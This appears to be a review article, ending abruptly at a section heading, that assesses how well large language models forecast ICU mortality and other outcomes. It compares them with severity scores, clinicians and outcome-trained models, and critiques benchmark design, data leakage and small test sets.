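# Large language models for prognosis in intensive care: how reliable they are and whether they are ready for clinical use

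## Prognosis in intensive care and how a forecast is judged

Prognosis in intensive care means forecasting a critically ill patient's outcome, most often whether the patient will leave hospital alive. Intensive care units (ICUs) treat people whose organs are failing, using ventilators, drugs that maintain blood pressure and machines that replace kidney function. Many patients still die. In *Contemporary validation of a SAPS 3 customized version* (Soares, Borges and colleagues, 2026), 16.4 percent of 262,198 patients treated in Brazilian and Uruguayan ICUs in 2022 and 2023 died in hospital. Doctors have always forecast such deaths by judgment. Since the early 1980s they have also had point scores, and more recently computer models fitted to hospital records. Large language models (LLMs), which developers train on very large amounts of text to answer written requests, are the newest option.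 A doctor can paste a patient's record into an LLM, ask how likely the patient is to die, and get an answer in seconds. Whether anyone should act on that answer depends on what the forecast is for and how well the older methods already work.

### What a prognosis is for

Doctors start forecasting before a patient reaches the ICU. According to *ICU physicians’ and internists’ survival predictions for patients evaluated for admission*, a doctor deciding on admission has to compare the patient's prospects on the ward with those in the ICU, because the expected gain in survival is one of the main reasons to admit someone. A patient who would recover on the ward gains little from intensive care, as does one who would die in either place, so the doctor needs more than a single estimate of the risk of death.

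Once treatment has begun, the forecast shapes what doctors tell families and the goals everyone agrees on. Families often want to know about more than survival. *Applications of generative artificial intelligence in outcome prediction in intensive care medicine* (Stamm, Bader-El-Den and colleagues, 2025) lists bodily function, new illnesses, quality of life and the ability to manage everyday activities among the outcomes of interest. But most research focuses on death, which is easier to define and count. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies of machine-learning models for ICU patients, 329 of which forecast short-term death.

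The forecast also informs decisions about whether to limit treatment, for instance by withdrawing a ventilator. In *Results from the national sepsis practice survey*, a postal survey about septic shock, physicians who read identical clinical information gave widely different predictions of hospital death, and those predictions were associated with advice to limit care. Families may therefore hear different prognoses depending on who is on duty, which is one argument for a second, more consistent opinion. If that opinion is a score, Liberski, Czajka and colleagues (2026) argue in *Prognosis Prediction in Adult Intensive Care* that a high value should prompt an earlier and franker conversation about goals of care but does not by itself justify withholding treatment.

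Hospitals also use forecasts to compare units. They add up the predicted risks of death for all the patients in a unit to get the expected number of deaths, then divide the actual number of deaths by the expected number to get the standardised mortality ratio. A ratio below 1 means that fewer patients died than predicted from their condition on arrival.

Overestimating and underestimating the risk of death cause different harms. An overestimate can keep a patient out of the ICU, or make a family more likely to stop treatment that would have worked. If the patient then dies, the death seems to confirm the forecast, so the error tends to go unnoticed. An underestimate can leave a deteriorating patient on a ward. It can also prolong invasive treatment that has no prospect of success and leave the family unprepared for the patient's death. When units are compared, overestimates make all of them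 look better, because even a mediocre unit appears to save patients who were never in that much danger.

### How a forecast is judged

A forecasting method can rank patients by risk in the wrong order, or it can rank them correctly but give inaccurate probabilities. Researchers measure these faults separately.

Discrimination is the ability to rank patients by risk. It is usually measured by the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If one patient who died and one who survived are picked at random, the AUROC is the chance that the method gave the higher risk to the one who died, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted risks, so changing the risks without changing their order does not affect it.

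Calibration is how closely predicted risks match what happens. Of the patients given a 30 percent risk of death, about 30 in 100 should die. Researchers check this by grouping patients by predicted risk and comparing each group's average prediction with its death rate. Many also report a calibration slope, which is 1 when the spread of the predicted risks is right and below 1 when high predictions are too high and low predictions are too low.

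A model can rank patients correctly by risk and still be poorly calibrated. In a hypothetical example, 160 of 1,000 ICU patients die. Model A sorts the patients into four groups and predicts each group's risk exactly. Model B sorts them into the same groups but predicts twice the actual risk for each.

| Patients in group | Deaths in group | Risk from model A | Risk from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
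| 500 | 25 | 5% | 10% |
| 200 | 30 | 15% | 30% |
| 200 | 60 | 30% | 60% |
| 100 | 45 | 45% | 90% |

With 160 deaths and 840 survivors, there are 134,400 ways to pair a patient who died with one who lived. The patient who died has the higher predicted risk in 88,275 of these pairs, and the two tie in another 27,850. Counting each tie as half a pair gives 102,200 out of 134,400, so both models have an AUROC of 0.76.

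To act on a predicted risk, the staff need a threshold above which they class a patient as likely to die. Suppose they set it at 40 percent and invite the family of every patient above it to discuss limits on treatment. They would invite 100 families using model A and 300 using model B, and 140 of the 200 additional patients would survive. With model B, the staff would also tell the 100 families in the bottom row that the risk of death is 90 percent, although 55 of those patients would survive.

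Sensitivity is the share of deaths with a predicted risk above the threshold, and specificity is the share of survivors with a predicted risk below it. At a threshold of 40 percent, model A has a sensitivity of 28 percent and a specificity of 93 percent, while model B has a sensitivity of 66 percent and a specificity of 77 percent. Lowering model A's threshold to 20 percent flags exactly the same 300 patients as model B, so model B's higher sensitivity reflects no extra information. Of those 300 patients, 105 die, so the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who die, is 35 percent. Where to put the threshold depends on how bad a missed death is compared with a false alarm, and a measure called net benefit quantifies this trade-off.

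The Brier score responds to both kinds of fault. It is the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome,

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

where N is the number of patients, pᵢ is the stated risk for patient i, and yᵢ is 1 if that patient died and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. Model A scores 0.116 and model B 0.160. A forecaster who gave all 1,000 patients the average risk of 16 percent, without looking at any of them, would score 0.134. So model B, with a respectable AUROC, does worse on this measure than a forecast that ignores the patients altogether. The uninformed forecaster's score moves with the death rate (at 8 percent it would be 0.074), and for that reason a Brier score from one hospital means little beside one from another. Model B also predicts 320 deaths where 160 occur, which gives the unit a standardised mortality ratio of 0.5 and a reputation it has not earned.

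### Doctors, severity scores and trained models

Doctors can estimate a patient's prognosis at any time and at no extra cost, so any tool has to add something to that estimate. An older meta-analysis of 12 observational studies, *Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit*, found that ICU doctors distinguished survivors from non-survivors better than scores did in the first 24 hours. In the seven studies that allowed a summary curve, the area under the curve was 0.85 for doctors and 0.63 for scores. The meta-analysis still concluded that both were only moderately accurate and of limited use for decisions on the first day.

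Results from single studies vary around that result. Patrício, Marques and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting hospital mortality*, found that SAPS II (a forerunner of SAPS 3, described below) predicted better than doctors, with an AUROC of 0.84 against 0.77 for consultants and 0.67 for residents, but the study had 72 patients and 18 deaths, and the margins of error overlap. Bogaert, Depauw and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy of ICU nurses versus physicians*, asked staff in Ghent about 162 surgical patients. The AUROC for predicting death in the ICU was 0.90 for doctors and 0.85 for nurses, a difference that chance could explain. The gap between the professions was much wider in Shanghai, where Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy of physician and nurse predictions for 28-day prognosis in ICU*, found that doctors predicted the 28-day outcome correctly in 90.1 percent of cases and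 nurses in 64.4 percent. Percent correct can mislead, though, because in the invented unit above, someone who predicted survival for every patient would be right 84 percent of the time and would miss every death.

Doctors' forecasts can be much less accurate before admission, when they have had less time to observe and treat the patient. Ramos, Dias and Forte (2018), in *Physicians' ability to predict hospital mortality in acutely deteriorating patients*, recorded forecasts at 2,374 referrals to intensive care in a Brazilian hospital. Sensitivity was 31 percent, specificity 91 percent and AUROC 0.61. The doctors were seldom wrong when they expected a death, but 34 percent of the patients they expected to survive without disability died. The doctors' level of expertise did not affect their accuracy.

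Doctors' percentages are not well calibrated either. In *Acute internal medicine physicians’ clinical intuition based on acute care telephone referral*, a study of emergency patients in general rather than ICU patients, the doctors reached an AUROC of 0.73 but overestimated the risk of death on average, with a calibration slope below 1. Estimates also differ by profession. In *The simple observational critical care studies*, a student, a nurse and a physician each assessed the same newly admitted patients in a Dutch ICU. The students predicted that 11 percent would die in hospital, the nurses 15 percent and the physicians 17 percent.

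Severity scores use fixed rules to convert early measurements into points that indicate how ill a patient is or how likely the patient is to die. APACHE II (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation), published in 1985, adds up points for the worst values of 12 physiological measurements over 24 hours, plus points for age and chronic illness. Its developers used data from 5,815 patients in 13 hospitals. Liberski and colleagues report that a score of 20 to 24 corresponds to a 40 percent risk of death in a medical patient and 30 percent in a surgical one. SAPS 3 (Simplified Acute Physiology Score), from 2005, uses 20 variables from around the time of admission, and the patient's state before admission accounts for half of its explanatory power. Both scores estimate the risk of death in hospital, and their developers built them mainly to compare groups of patients.

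SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) instead tracks organ failure. It gives each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points, and staff can repeat it daily to see whether the organs are getting worse or recovering. The 1996 paper that introduced it warned against using it to estimate an individual's risk of death, but researchers still do, with fair results. In 2025, *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, by Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, updated the score with data from 3.34 million ICU stays in nine countries, and the AUROC for death in the ICU rose from 0.77 to 0.79. In Polish units, Liberski and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.84 for SAPS II, APACHE II and SOFA, but 0.66 to 0.71 for deaths after discharge.

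These figures vary with the patients being scored. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* reports an AUROC of 0.85 for patients aged 18 to 44 and 0.72 for those 75 and over, and SOFA-2 also underpredicted deaths in the older group. *Comparative performance of APACHE II, SOFA, and Charlson Comorbidity Index* found AUROCs of only 0.69 for APACHE II and 0.68 for SOFA in a group of sepsis patients, 51 percent of whom died and nearly all of whom needed a ventilator. Ranking patients by risk is harder when all of them are very ill. An LLM's AUROC therefore means little on its own and should be compared with a score's AUROC on the same patients.

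The scores are weakest in calibration, and SAPS 3 provides a real, milder version of models A and B. Soares and colleagues converted the same points into risks with two equations, the standard one and a version adjusted to recent Brazilian data. A patient with 60 points has a predicted risk of death of 36 percent with the standard equation and 30 percent with the adjusted one. Risk rises with points in both equations, so they rank patients identically and have the same AUROC, 0.841. But the standard equation predicted that 19.0 percent of patients would die and the adjusted one 16.6 percent, while 16.4 percent actually died. The Brier scores were almost the same, at 0.102 for the standard equation and 0.100 for the adjusted one. The standardised mortality ratios used to compare units differed more, with a median of 0.83 with the standard equation and 0.95 with the adjusted one.

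Larger errors are common. In Mexico, López-Marquez, Álvarez-Maldonado and Cerón-Díaz (2026), in *External Validation of the Simplified Acute Physiology Score-3*, found that the score predicted a mortality of 31.0 percent in 5,033 patients, but actual mortality was 24.1 percent. The simpler SMS-ICU score did far worse across the registries in *Evaluation of the SMS-ICU score for multicontinental use*, where the ratio of actual to expected deaths ranged from 0.28 to 6.18.

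An outcome-trained model is a statistical or machine-learning model fitted to data from past patients whose outcomes are known. A popular type, XGBoost, builds hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors left by those before it. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Models Versus Conventional Scoring Systems* (Pradhan, Shekhar and colleagues, 2026) compared such models with APACHE, SOFA and SAPS across ten studies and found that the models' AUROCs were 0.04 to 0.19 higher. That range is a rough guide at best, because the paper's table gives identical figures for two different studies. The studies reported calibration too unevenly for the results to be pooled.

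Models also lose some of their advantage over severity scores when they are used at a new hospital. Only 84 of the 572 studies that Rockenschaub and colleagues reviewed included external validation, which tests a model on patients from a hospital whose data were not used to build it. When researchers ran this test, the AUROC fell by 0.037 on average, and by more than 0.05 in about half the studies, so a gain of 0.04 over a severity score could disappear entirely.

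One model illustrates what a good AUROC means in practice. Piasecki, Adamczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Early prognostication for ICU patients with combined respiratory and circulatory failure*, trained XGBoost on Amsterdam patients who needed both a ventilator and drugs to support the circulation, about a quarter of whom died in the ICU. On 964 patients held back for testing, the model had an AUROC of 0.831, a Brier score of 0.130 and a calibration slope of 0.828, so its predicted risks were somewhat too extreme. At a risk threshold of 50 percent, its specificity was 93 percent, but it missed half the deaths.

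The threshold explains much of that. In *Parsimonious Logistic Regression Models for 90-Day Mortality Prediction*, a model that combined SOFA and APACHE II identified fewer than four in ten deaths at a 50 percent threshold and nearly nine in ten at a lower threshold chosen from the data. Lower thresholds also cause more false alarms, especially where death is rare. The XGBoost model in *STREAM* had an AUROC of 0.873 at 24 hours, but only 18 to 28 percent of the patients it flagged died in the ICU, depending on the time of the forecast.

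For an ordinary mix of ICU patients, an LLM with an AUROC below about 0.8 ranks risk no better than a points score that anyone can work out on a free web calculator. To compete with outcome-trained models at the hospitals where those models were trained, it needs an AUROC of about 0.85 or higher. *Early prediction of mortality upon intensive care unit admission*, with data on 79,657 admissions to two hospitals, reports an AUROC of 0.856 for predicting death in the ICU from information available at admission.

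### How a language model arrives at a risk

An LLM works on text, so doctors' and nurses' notes can go in as they are. Structured data, the numbers and codes in the record, must first be written out as a list or as sentences, such as "age 71, lactate 4.2, on a ventilator since 03:00". The model receives this text with an instruction to estimate the patient's risk of dying in hospital.

The model then writes its reply one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and at each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Researchers can get a forecast from the model in several ways. They can ask for a percentage and use the number it writes. They can ask for a class, such as "high risk" or a yes or no. They can also ask for a yes or no and use the probability the model gave to the word "yes" as the risk.

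None of these numbers is inherently tied to death rates. Developers fit an outcome-trained model by adjusting it until its predicted risks agree with what happened to real patients, so its average forecast is about right, at least in the hospital where it was trained. They train an LLM first to predict text and later to produce answers that people or automated graders approve of. Neither stage routinely includes checking whether about 35 in 100 similar patients die when the model says "35 percent." The probability of the word "yes" describes only how well the word fits as a continuation of the prompt.

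An LLM can still rank patients sensibly, because medical writing contains a lot of information about which findings signal a poor prognosis. Estimating each patient's actual risk of death is harder. ICU mortality ranged from 4.5 to 20.5 percent across the ten cohorts that Ranzani and colleagues analysed. Some of that variation reflects how sick the patients were, which the records would show, but some probably reflects whom each hospital admits, how it treats them and when it discharges them, little of which appears in one patient's notes. If two hospitals supplied the same notes, an LLM would have no basis for giving different estimates.

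Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death*, carried out the procedure with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that is far behind the strongest models of December 2026. Their patients came from MIMIC, a public collection of de-identified records from one Boston hospital. All had entered intensive care through the emergency department with acute kidney failure. The researchers combined each patient's notes from the first 24 hours and asked the model for a one-word answer, yes or no. The prompt was zero-shot, meaning it contained no example cases. They asked the question 30 times per patient and each time recorded the ten most likely tokens for the answer, which together held at least 99 percent of the probability. They then added up the probability assigned to tokens containing "yes" to get the probability of death.

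The researchers prompted GPT-4o to answer yes if a patient's note suggested that the patient was "at risk of in-hospital death". It answered yes for 93 percent of the patients who died and 87 percent of those who survived. The researchers had balanced the sample so that half the patients had died, which makes the result look better than it would on a ward. In the full cohort, 19.3 percent died. With the same sensitivity and specificity there, about 20 percent of the flagged patients would die, so a yes would carry almost no information. The wording of the prompt may partly explain the false alarms, because "at risk" fairly describes someone in intensive care with failing kidneys, whether or not they later go home.

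The model's probabilities were no more reliable than its written answers. For many survivors, it assigned nearly all the probability to "yes". Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues then tried to correct this with conformal prediction, which uses patients with known outcomes to decide whether a forecast should give one answer or include both death and survival. They aimed for forecasts that included the true outcome for 90 percent of patients. The method achieved 90.4 percent overall, but 99.7 percent for patients who died and only 81.1 percent for survivors. Reaching this coverage meant giving both answers for 67 percent of patients.

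## Benchmarks on public hospital databases

Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues tested one model on patients with one condition, whereas a benchmark compares many models on the same set of patients and outcomes. Hospitals seldom release records, so most benchmarks for intensive care rely on MIMIC, the Boston collection. Its older release, MIMIC-III, covers 2001 to 2012, and the newer one, MIMIC-IV, continues to 2022. On these records, LLMs have predicted death in hospital with AUROCs ranging from chance level to 0.98. Some of that variation is due to model size, but much of it depends on what information the researchers put in the prompt and how late in the hospital stay that information came from.

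### A forecast from the first day's notes

*ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison, covering 15 GPT-style LLMs, five BERT-style models and 11 conventional methods. The GPT-style models, which write answers, include GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. BERT-style models are older and much smaller language models that convert text into a list of numbers. Researchers usually fine-tune them (train them further) on patients whose outcomes are known. The conventional methods include XGBoost and several neural networks designed for hospital records. The team ran the LLMs in April and September 2025, so the comparison does not include the strongest models of December 2026.

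Only one of the benchmark's tasks tests early prediction of death. For patients in MIMIC-III, the researchers combined all physicians' and nurses' notes from the first 24 hours after admission, deleted words such as "expired" and "deceased", and asked each model how likely the patient was to die in hospital. The LLMs worked zero-shot and wrote out their reasoning before giving a probability. DeepSeek-R1 reached an AUROC of 0.908, GPT-5 0.898 and DeepSeek-V3.1, in its reasoning mode, 0.884. GatorTron, the best fine-tuned BERT-style model, reached 0.880.

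An AUROC near 0.90 is high for a model that never trained on the hospital's outcomes. Severity scores usually reach about 0.8 on a mixed group of ICU patients. But Zhu and colleagues did not run a severity score on these patients, so APACHE II might also have done unusually well on them. For the death forecasts, they measured how well DeepSeek-R1 ranked patients by risk but not its calibration, so its stated risks could be far too high or too low.

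The comparison with GatorTron was also uneven. GatorTron read at most 512 tokens per patient, a few hundred words, while the LLMs read up to 8,192. A day of ICU notes can easily exceed 512 tokens, in which case GatorTron would have processed only the start of the record. Zhu and colleagues note that GatorTron also had an advantage, because its training text included MIMIC-III notes. It is unknown how far these two differences offset each other. In *CliniBench*, another benchmark on admission notes, drawn from MIMIC-IV, three trained BERT-type classifiers consistently beat 12 LLMs. The models in that benchmark predicted discharge diagnoses rather than death, so the results do not contradict each other, but they are evidence against a general rule that prompting now beats fine-tuning on notes.

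### How precise a test on 200 patients is

The researchers fine-tuned GatorTron on 8,750 patients, 863 of whom died, but tested every model on only 200 patients, 20 of whom died. With so few deaths, a model's AUROC falls by 0.05 if it gives just one patient who died a lower risk than every survivor instead of a higher one. That is more than the gap between DeepSeek-R1 and GatorTron.

A formula that Hanley and McNeil published in 1982 gives the standard error of an AUROC, the typical distance between the measured value and the one a very large sample would give. For an AUROC of A, measured on d patients who died and s who survived, it is

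SE² = [A(1 − A) + (d − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (s − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (d × s)

Here Q₁ = A/(2 − A) approximates the chance that two random patients who died both rank above one random survivor, and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) the chance that one patient who died ranks above two random survivors. With A = 0.90, d = 20 and s = 180, Q₁ is 0.818 and Q₂ is 0.853. The three terms in the bracket are 0.090, 0.155 and 7.631. Their sum divided by 3,600 is 0.00219, and the square root of that is 0.047.

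The 95 percent confidence interval for an AUROC of 0.90 therefore runs from about 0.81 to 0.99. At the bottom of that range, the model would be no better than a points score. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small number of deaths, so adding survivors would barely narrow the interval. The researchers would need about 4,400 patients, including 440 who died, to reduce the standard error to 0.01 at the same death rate.

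Comparing two models on the same patients is more precise than this suggests, because an unusually easy or hard set of patients raises or lowers both scores together. If r is the correlation between the two AUROCs, the standard error of the gap is about 0.047 × √(2(1 − r)), or 0.066 if r is 0, 0.047 if it is 0.5 and 0.030 if it is 0.8. DeepSeek-R1's lead of 0.028 over GatorTron would be significant at the usual 5 percent level only if the correlation exceeded 0.95, which is hard to believe of two models that read different amounts of each file. Zhu and colleagues call the lead a significant improvement, but by this estimate neither it nor the gap of 0.010 between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 can be distinguished from chance.

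A tie with GatorTron is still useful in practice because DeepSeek-R1 required only a prompt, not data from thousands of local patients with known outcomes. A hospital can also run DeepSeek-R1 on its own computers, without sending notes to an outside company.

### Reading the outcome from a finished record

The highest scores in the benchmark come from discharge summaries in MIMIC-IV. For predicting death in hospital, DeepSeek-V3.1 reached 0.979, GPT-5 0.976 and OpenAI's smaller o3-mini 0.975. But doctors write discharge summaries when the stay is over, so the text contains many clues to whether the patient went home or died, such as a follow-up appointment or a decision to give comfort care only. Deleting "expired" and "deceased" does not remove these clues.

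This is leakage, meaning the input contains information from after the moment of prediction. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge it and describe the task as document classification, a stand-in for automated coding of records. In their abstract, however, they write that LLMs "decisively outperform" fine-tuned models on clinical notes without making this distinction, so someone who reads only the abstract could mistake 0.979 for a forecasting score. The task is easy enough that Gemma-3-4B, a Google model small enough for a laptop, scored 0.966 on it in *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study that the team later updated with runs from April 2025. The sample answer in the prompt described a patient on the way to a palliative care ward.

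Predicting 30-day readmission from the same summaries is a fairer test, because the summary is written before the patient can return. o3-mini reached a zero-shot AUROC of 0.876 and GPT-5 reached 0.863, compared with 0.760 for the fine-tuned GatorTron in the earlier version. The gap is wide enough to take seriously, given that 53 of the 200 test patients were readmitted.

The readmission result is harder to interpret because the researchers counted a death within 30 days of discharge as a readmission, and their 200 test patients included the 17 who had died in hospital. If those 17 counted as readmitted, the models could have identified them from the same traces as before. If o3-mini ranked them almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98, its AUROC for the other 36 patients counted as readmitted would be about 0.83, which is still good.

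GPT-5's results depended heavily on the input, even though the model and the patient database were the same in all six cells.

| GPT-5, MIMIC-IV (AUROC) | Discharge summary | Structured data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.976 | 0.813 | 0.920 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.863 | 0.657 | 0.738 |

Adding the structured data to the summary made GPT-5 worse at both tasks. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers act as noise and dilute the strongest signals, and they warn against assuming that more data in the prompt is better. Changing the order and wording of the combined prompt changed the scores, but often did not bring them up to the level of the summary alone. Combining both kinds of data did not harm the performance of trained models in the same way. One reached 0.956 for death, compared with 0.943 for the best model trained on structured data, and another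 reached 0.822 for readmission, compared with 0.825.

In these tests the summary revealed the outcome, so almost anything added to it could only distract the model. The results therefore do not justify leaving laboratory values out of the prompt. Notes from the first day in the ICU do not reveal the outcome, and a rising lactate may be the most informative item in the file at that point. The benchmark does not test first-day notes combined with first-day measurements, which is the information a doctor would have.

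### Why trained models lead on structured data

The structured-data mortality task also used data from the whole stay. The researchers gave the models 17 physiological measurements per day, up to the day of discharge or death, and for stays longer than a week they kept the final seven days in daily detail. Blood pressure and consciousness are very different on the last day of life than on the day a patient goes home. The scores therefore measure how well a model detects an outcome that is imminent or has already happened.

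Neural networks trained on patient outcomes did best on this task. AdaCare, a network designed for hospital records, scored 0.943 after training on 8,750 patients, compared with 0.813 for GPT-5. For readmission, a simpler network scored 0.825, compared with GPT-5's 0.657. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the trained models' better handling of numerical values and patterns over time. A trained network learns from thousands of patients' measurements and outcomes how much a given fall in oxygen saturation over two days raises the risk at the hospital that supplied the data. An LLM has to use general medical knowledge to interpret a list that can run to several thousand tokens, with "NaN" wherever a value is missing. Training also teaches a model how the outcome is defined, including oddities such as counting deaths as readmissions.

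Models trained on outcomes can still predict poorly. In the earlier tables, XGBoost reached only 0.646 for death after training on all 8,750 patients, and a single decision tree reached 0.518. In another benchmark, described below, XGBoost reached 0.909 on first-day data from the same hospital. Something in the set-up probably weakened the tree-based models in the earlier tables, so an LLM that beat them there would not necessarily beat XGBoost at its best.

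LLMs look better against conventional methods when training data are scarce. Zhu and colleagues also trained the conventional methods on only ten patients, five from each outcome group. AdaCare's score for predicting death then dropped to 0.800, XGBoost's to 0.558, and most of the others' to between 0.56 and 0.75. GPT-4o scored 0.860. The researchers call that result zero-shot, but the prompt contained example cases, so it would usually be called few-shot. Without the examples, GPT-4o scored 0.762, below AdaCare. The test set is too small to distinguish GPT-5's 0.813 from AdaCare's 0.800.

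The researchers conclude from this that LLMs are promising for new diseases, when no hospital has many past cases yet, but a small trained model did better on a new disease in their own data. The third dataset contains 73 laboratory tests and vital signs for 485 COVID-19 patients admitted to Tongji Hospital in the first outbreak. CatBoost, a method similar to XGBoost, scored 0.994 for predicting death after training on ten of these patients, while GPT-4o scored 0.968 at best and DeepSeek-R1 0.906. Here too the data ran to the end of the stay, which made the task easy, and some other methods did badly with ten cases (XGBoost scored 0.627). Still, a clinic facing a new disease with ten known outcomes should try a small trained model before assuming that an LLM will do better.

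The LLMs did worst at forecasting length of stay, again on the Tongji patients. A fully trained recurrent neural network, which processes measurements in time order, was off by 2.1 days on average. With ten training cases, the best method was off by 3.2 days. DeepSeek-R1 was off by 12.9 days and GPT-4o by 14.6, although the average stay was about seven days. Errors that large must come mostly from overestimates, because a forecast that is too short cannot be off by more than the stay itself. The prompt may explain part of the error. In the earlier version, it defined length of stay as the time from admission to discharge, but the published paper gives the target as the days remaining. If the researchers asked for the total stay and scored the answers against the days remaining, the LLMs could not have done well.

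### Seven outcomes and a second comparison

*REACT-LLM* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the situation of a doctor on a patient's first day. It compared 15 LLMs with six conventional methods on seven outcomes in MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. The input was structured data: age and type of admission, 65 common diagnoses, 27 procedures, the drugs given in the first 24 hours, and the median of each of 115 vital signs and laboratory results from the same period. The researchers turned these data into a short narrative for the LLMs. They trained the conventional methods on 6,600 patients and tested both those methods and the LLMs on 600. They left the conventional methods on their default settings, so a hospital with a competent data team could probably get better results from them.

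For four of the outcomes in MIMIC-III, the best AUROCs were:

| Outcome | Patients with the outcome | Best trained model | Best LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 27.0% | 0.909 (XGBoost) | 0.870 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| Stay longer than 14 days | 29.1% | 0.855 (logistic regression) | 0.712 (Gemini Pro) |
| Sepsis in the ICU | 46.9% | 0.823 (random forest) | 0.689 (Qwen3-235b) |
| Readmission within 30 days | 13.6% | 0.733 (logistic regression) | 0.523 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |

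No LLM had a higher AUROC than the best trained model on any of the seven outcomes. For death, the gap was a modest 0.039. The test included 162 deaths, which gives each AUROC a standard error of a little under 0.02, so the gap is probably real but not certain. The gaps on the other outcomes in the table are three to five times as large. Most of the LLMs had AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.86 for death, which is typical of severity scores.

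For readmission, most of the LLMs scored below 0.5, meaning that they tended to rank patients in the wrong order. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.43. This is most likely because the benchmark counts only new admissions, and more than a quarter of the patients died in hospital and so could not be readmitted. An LLM that gives the sickest patients the highest risk of readmission will rank many of those who died near the top, and each of them counts as an error. Logistic regression learned from the training cases that the very sickest patients do not return. Zhu and colleagues counted deaths after discharge as readmissions, so giving the sickest patients the highest risk helped the LLMs in their benchmark. Part of the gap between 0.523 and 0.876 therefore comes from the different definitions of readmission, and part from the difference between structured data and a written summary.

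The first-day data may also contain leakage. In MIMIC, billing staff assign the diagnosis and procedure codes after the patient has left. If the 65 diagnoses and 27 procedures come from these codes, the models received information that nobody had on the first day. In addition, one of the seven outcomes, admission to the ICU within 12 hours of reaching the hospital, was already known by the time the 24 hours of data were complete. These problems can raise every model's score, so the ranking of the models is more trustworthy than their absolute scores.

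Wang and colleagues tried to improve the predictions of six LLMs by giving them only the measurements that might cause the outcome. They selected these measurements with three algorithms that search data for causal links. On average this did not reliably help, and one of the algorithms clearly made the predictions worse. A measurement can help predict an outcome without causing it, so leaving it out can make predictions less accurate. Letting the LLMs choose the measurements themselves worked about as well as giving them all the measurements. Gemini Pro's average AUROC over the seven outcomes was 0.656 with its own selection and 0.657 with the full list.

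In both large benchmarks, a good model trained on thousands of local patients beats an LLM on structured data, and LLMs predict death better than readmission. Medical texts describe the signs that precede death extensively. Whether a patient comes back within a month also depends on the hospital's discharge policy, the family at home and the beds available elsewhere, none of which appear in a table of laboratory values.

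Both benchmarks, however, take all or most of their patients from Boston. The *ICU Time-Series Prediction Benchmark*, known as PULSE, uses MIMIC-IV as well as eICU, which covers many American hospitals, and the Swiss database HiRID. It compares LLMs with trained models such as XGBoost on predicting death, sepsis and acute kidney injury, which Wang and colleagues also used as outcomes. Because it reports results for each database separately, readers can check whether an LLM ranks patients equally well in both countries and whether the trained models keep their lead.

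### GPT-4 and the problem of rare outcomes

Older models did far worse. *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with gradient-boosted trees, the model family that includes XGBoost. In MIMIC-IV, the models predicted at emergency department triage whether a patient would move to the ICU within 24 hours. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, they predicted whether a patient would go home within 24 hours. The LLM tests used 1,500 patients from each dataset.

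| | Transfer to ICU, Boston: AUROC | Brier score | Discharge, Vanderbilt: AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.517 | 0.060 | 0.537 | 0.384 |
| GPT-4 | 0.602 | 0.219 | 0.629 | 0.251 |
| Trained trees | 0.894 | 0.042 | 0.847 | 0.134 |

Adding five solved cases to the prompt barely changed GPT-4's AUROC. GPT-5 scored far higher when Zhu and colleagues tested it, but the tasks differ too much for the gap to measure progress. The Vanderbilt task also suited LLMs poorly because its 15 most important inputs came from the audit log, which records what staff do in the hospital's computer system. Trained tree models can learn that certain log activity precedes a discharge, a pattern that medical textbooks don't teach.

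GPT-3.5 could hardly tell patients apart in Boston (AUROC 0.517), but it had a low Brier score because the outcome was rare. Its score of 0.060 was much better than GPT-4's 0.219 and not far from the trees' 0.042. If 6 in 100 emergency patients go to the ICU, a model that predicts a risk of 0 percent for everybody has a Brier score of 0.06. A model that assigns many patients a risk of 40 or 50 percent scores far worse, even if it ranks patients slightly better. On the Vanderbilt task, GPT-3.5 ranked patients about as poorly as in Boston, but its Brier score was 0.384, worse than the 0.25 that results from predicting 50 percent for every patient.

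The same problem affects *Benchmarking LLMs for Predictive Applications in the Intensive Care Units*, by Malhotra, Devadiga and colleagues (2025). They tried to predict from physicians' notes in MIMIC-III which patients would have an abnormal shock index the next day. The shock index is the heart rate divided by the systolic blood pressure, and they treated a value of 0.7 or more as abnormal. They used GatorTron, Llama 8B and Mistral 7B to convert the notes into numbers and trained ordinary classifiers on those, rather than putting questions to the language models.

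Malhotra and colleagues highlight a weighted recall of 80.5 percent with GatorTron. Weighted recall is equal to the overall share of patients classified correctly. Of the 442 patients, 355 had a normal shock index, so answering "no shock" every time would score 80.3 percent. The AUROC is more informative. It reached 0.68 at best with GatorTron and 0.75 with Word2Vec, a method from 2013. Malhotra and colleagues conclude that larger language models are not inherently better at predicting clinical events. The data support this conclusion for small models used in this way, but have little bearing on a model like GPT-5 that reads the notes and answers a question about them.

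### Fairness between groups of patients

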